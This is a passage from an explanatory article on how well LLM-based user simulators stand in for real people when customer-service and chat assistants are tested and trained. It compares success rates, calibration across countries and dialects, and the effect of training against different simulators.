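Assistants succeeded less often with each of the four simulators fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human, including UserLM-8b, than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following the complex task instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It also gave nearly twice as many names, order numbers and other identifiers per message as people did.

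Their index of similarity to human users averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for agreement with people's ratings and one for calibration. To measure calibration, they sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between simulated and human success rates across the levels. These are some of the results:

| Simulated customer | Similarity index (100 = perfect) | Calibration error (percentage points) |
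|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 |
| UserLM-8b | 62.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted success rates as well as another group of people did, but only three of the 31 simulators had a lower similarity index. GPT-5.1 resembled people more closely but was much worse at predicting success. Claude's result may be partly luck, because errors on individual tasks can cancel out within a difficulty level. Still, a simulator that resembles people more closely overall won't necessarily give a more accurate success rate.

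The index also reveals little about diversity collapse. For each behaviour, it compares the simulator's average M with the human average H using the formula

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7. Nearly all the measures are averages or rates like this one. Such measures can show that GPT-4o rarely writes terse messages, but not how much its simulated customers differ from one another.

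Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, while people did so in 6%. Its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

The human success rate is an imperfect standard. τ-bench counts a conversation as successful if the final database matches the expected one, but participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to have succeeded. The same automatic check applies to simulated and human conversations, so the comparison is fair, but the human success rate of 63.6% does not measure how many people were satisfied.

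*MIMESIS* reports an even larger gap with newer models. A GPT-5.5 assistant succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading general models played the user, but only 63.6% of the time with people. With simulators trained to play users, its success rate came within 10.3 points of the human rate. However, the human rate is identical to the one measured with GPT-5.2 in March. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, some of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better assistant than GPT-5.2.

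### Differences between countries and dialects

An average can be nearly right overall and still be wrong for particular groups. *Lost in Simulation* tested a GPT-4o assistant on 18 τ-bench retail tasks with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o also played the simulated customer, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the simulated success rate would be 50%. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

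| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but with about 40 people per group, moderate differences could easily have gone undetected. The difference between US dialects was significant: across all ages, the assistant succeeded on 50.6% of the tasks attempted by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those attempted by speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

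A developer who used only the default simulator would not see this gap. Matching the usual measures of style might not reveal it either, because the two groups wrote nearly the same number of words per turn (12.6 and 12.4) and were about equally polite. The clearest difference was in how often the assistant took the right action with the wrong details, which happened in 25.2% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.0% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

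The calibration errors are probably too high because the researchers used the same five simulated runs to choose the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An assistant that normally succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, which gives the task a simulated rate of zero. People succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks with a simulated rate of zero, and some of that gap may have come from this selection. The selection affects every group, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the size of the errors.

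When researchers told the simulator where its user came from by giving it a typical name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer also changed the same assistant's score across all 115 retail tasks, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

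### Whether a lower score is more accurate

In 2025, Naous and colleagues reported that a GPT-4o assistant's score on 65 coding and mathematics tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. They describe the lower score as a more realistic estimate of the assistant's performance with real users. But no real users attempted these tasks, so we don't know which score is more accurate.

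The results for each type of task suggest caution:

| Tasks | Information revealed by GPT-4o | Information revealed by UserLM-8b | Score with GPT-4o | Score with UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97.1% | 76.5% | 85% | 46% |
| Coding | 79.1% | 76.6% | 70% | 63% |

Judging from the averages, about 30% of the tasks were mathematics, and they account for about 70% of the total fall. Solving the mathematics problems required every fact in them, and revealing 76.5% of the facts in a five-fact problem leaves out more than one on average. Many of the assistant's failures may therefore have come from missing numbers rather than from UserLM-8b's varied phrasing.

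Real users leave things out too, but perhaps not as often. The 25-word limit on UserLM-8b's messages may have made it leave out more. The fall in coding scores is only seven points, but it is better evidence that wording and pace matter, because both simulators revealed similar amounts of information in those tasks. The τ-bench results also show that a fine-tuned simulator can make an assistant's score too low. Asking people to complete the same 65 tasks would settle the question.

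### Training assistants against different simulators

Training an assistant only with clear, patient users does little to teach it how to help anyone else. Mehri and colleagues argue that assistants generalise poorly to underrepresented users when the simulators used to train them lack diverse behaviour. In May 2026, Suh and colleagues published a controlled test of how much the choice of simulator matters. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, changing only the simulator. Two LLM judges scored each conversation.

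All the simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The simplest followed a role-playing prompt and wrote every message. Another started with real opening messages from WildChat, and a third added a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on WildChat's user messages and also started with real openings.

The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 held-out WildChat conversations in which the assistant writes the final reply. Judges checked each reply against a list of requirements.

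| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing, real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing, real openings and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator because both are based on WildChat. The user study is a more independent test. Its 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one.

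Participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%), a moderate improvement. They preferred it to the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time. Training with the role-playing simulator gave no detectable benefit, as participants preferred the resulting assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time.

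Some of this advantage may come from the real opening messages, which the simplest role-playing simulator lacked. But those messages can't explain all of it on WildBench, where the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also won 60.0% of comparisons against the one trained with a role-playing simulator that had real openings. The researchers appear to have trained each version of this assistant only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

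Suh and colleagues also paired the assistants with simulators that had not been used to train them. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulators are easier to satisfy than others.

| Simulator used in the test | Trained with role-playing | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
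| Role-playing with personas | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other WildChat data | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants (88.5 and 88.7), even though people could tell them apart. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator revealed the weakness. The last row uses other users' conversations, mostly with newer assistants, so the result is not limited to the simulator used in training, although the data still come from WildChat.

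*MIMESIS* found a similar pattern in October 2026. Across eight environments, assistants trained with its simulator did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with all nine simulators that neither group had trained with. But these tests used simulated users, so the results with 283 people are stronger evidence of a benefit to humans.

### What these comparisons leave mixed together

None of these studies isolates the effect of diversity collapse. Fine-tuned simulators and real people differ from role-playing simulators in variety, but also in tone, clarity and the order in which they reveal information. Any of these differences could have changed the assistants' results.

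The persona experiment comes closest to changing variety alone. Adding personas to real openings gave a WildBench win rate of 51.0%, which is within the margin of error of no effect. Adding personas did raise scores with the two fine-tuned simulators by about two points each. A few handwritten personas, chosen with equal probability, are a poor substitute for human variety, and they also changed how realistic the messages were.

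Suh and colleagues also sampled every simulator at a temperature of 0.7 and, at each step, excluded the least likely tokens, which together held about 10% of the probability. The fine-tuned simulator helped even though these settings narrowed its output. A cleaner experiment would generate a large pool of conversations with one fine-tuned simulator, select two sets with the same averages but different spreads, train an assistant on each set, and test both assistants with people.

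### Matching the behaviour that matters

For testing, a simulator should match the human spread in the behaviours that change the assistant's result. Let s(x) be the assistant's success rate with users who have a value x on some measure, such as message length. If the simulated and human averages are both μ, the error in the success rate is approximately

½ s″(μ) (σ²_sim − σ²_human)

where s″ measures how sharply the success rate curves and the σ² terms are the variances. If length has no effect on success, or a straight-line effect, the error is zero and only the average matters. The spread matters when success falls off at the extremes.

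For example, suppose the assistant's success rate is 0.9 − 0.0002(x − 30)², where x is the number of words in the user's message, so the assistant does best with 30-word messages. People who write messages of 5, 10, 15, 30 and 90 words would succeed 71% of the time on average. Simulated users who write messages of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 words would succeed 89% of the time, although the mean message length is the same.

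Dou and colleagues provide some evidence on which behaviours matter. In mathematics tutoring, describing to the simulator how each user interacts, including message length and requests for clarification, raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of assistants from 0.61 to 0.77. Describing only writing style had little effect. In document writing, a full profile that also covered the user's preferences worked best, raising the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70. These correlations measure whether a simulator ranks assistants correctly, but not whether its success rates are accurate.

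To apply the rule, developers need some real conversations with the assistant under test. They can look for behaviours that are more common in failures than in successes, then check the spread of those behaviours with variance ratios and cluster shares. They should also compare the success rates of simulated and real users within each group, since simulated vague users may be easier to help than real ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the ranking of assistants stays the same.

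The user behaviours that matter for testing can change with the assistant. A new version might handle vague requests well but lose track of long messages, so a simulator adequate for testing the old version may not be adequate for the new one.
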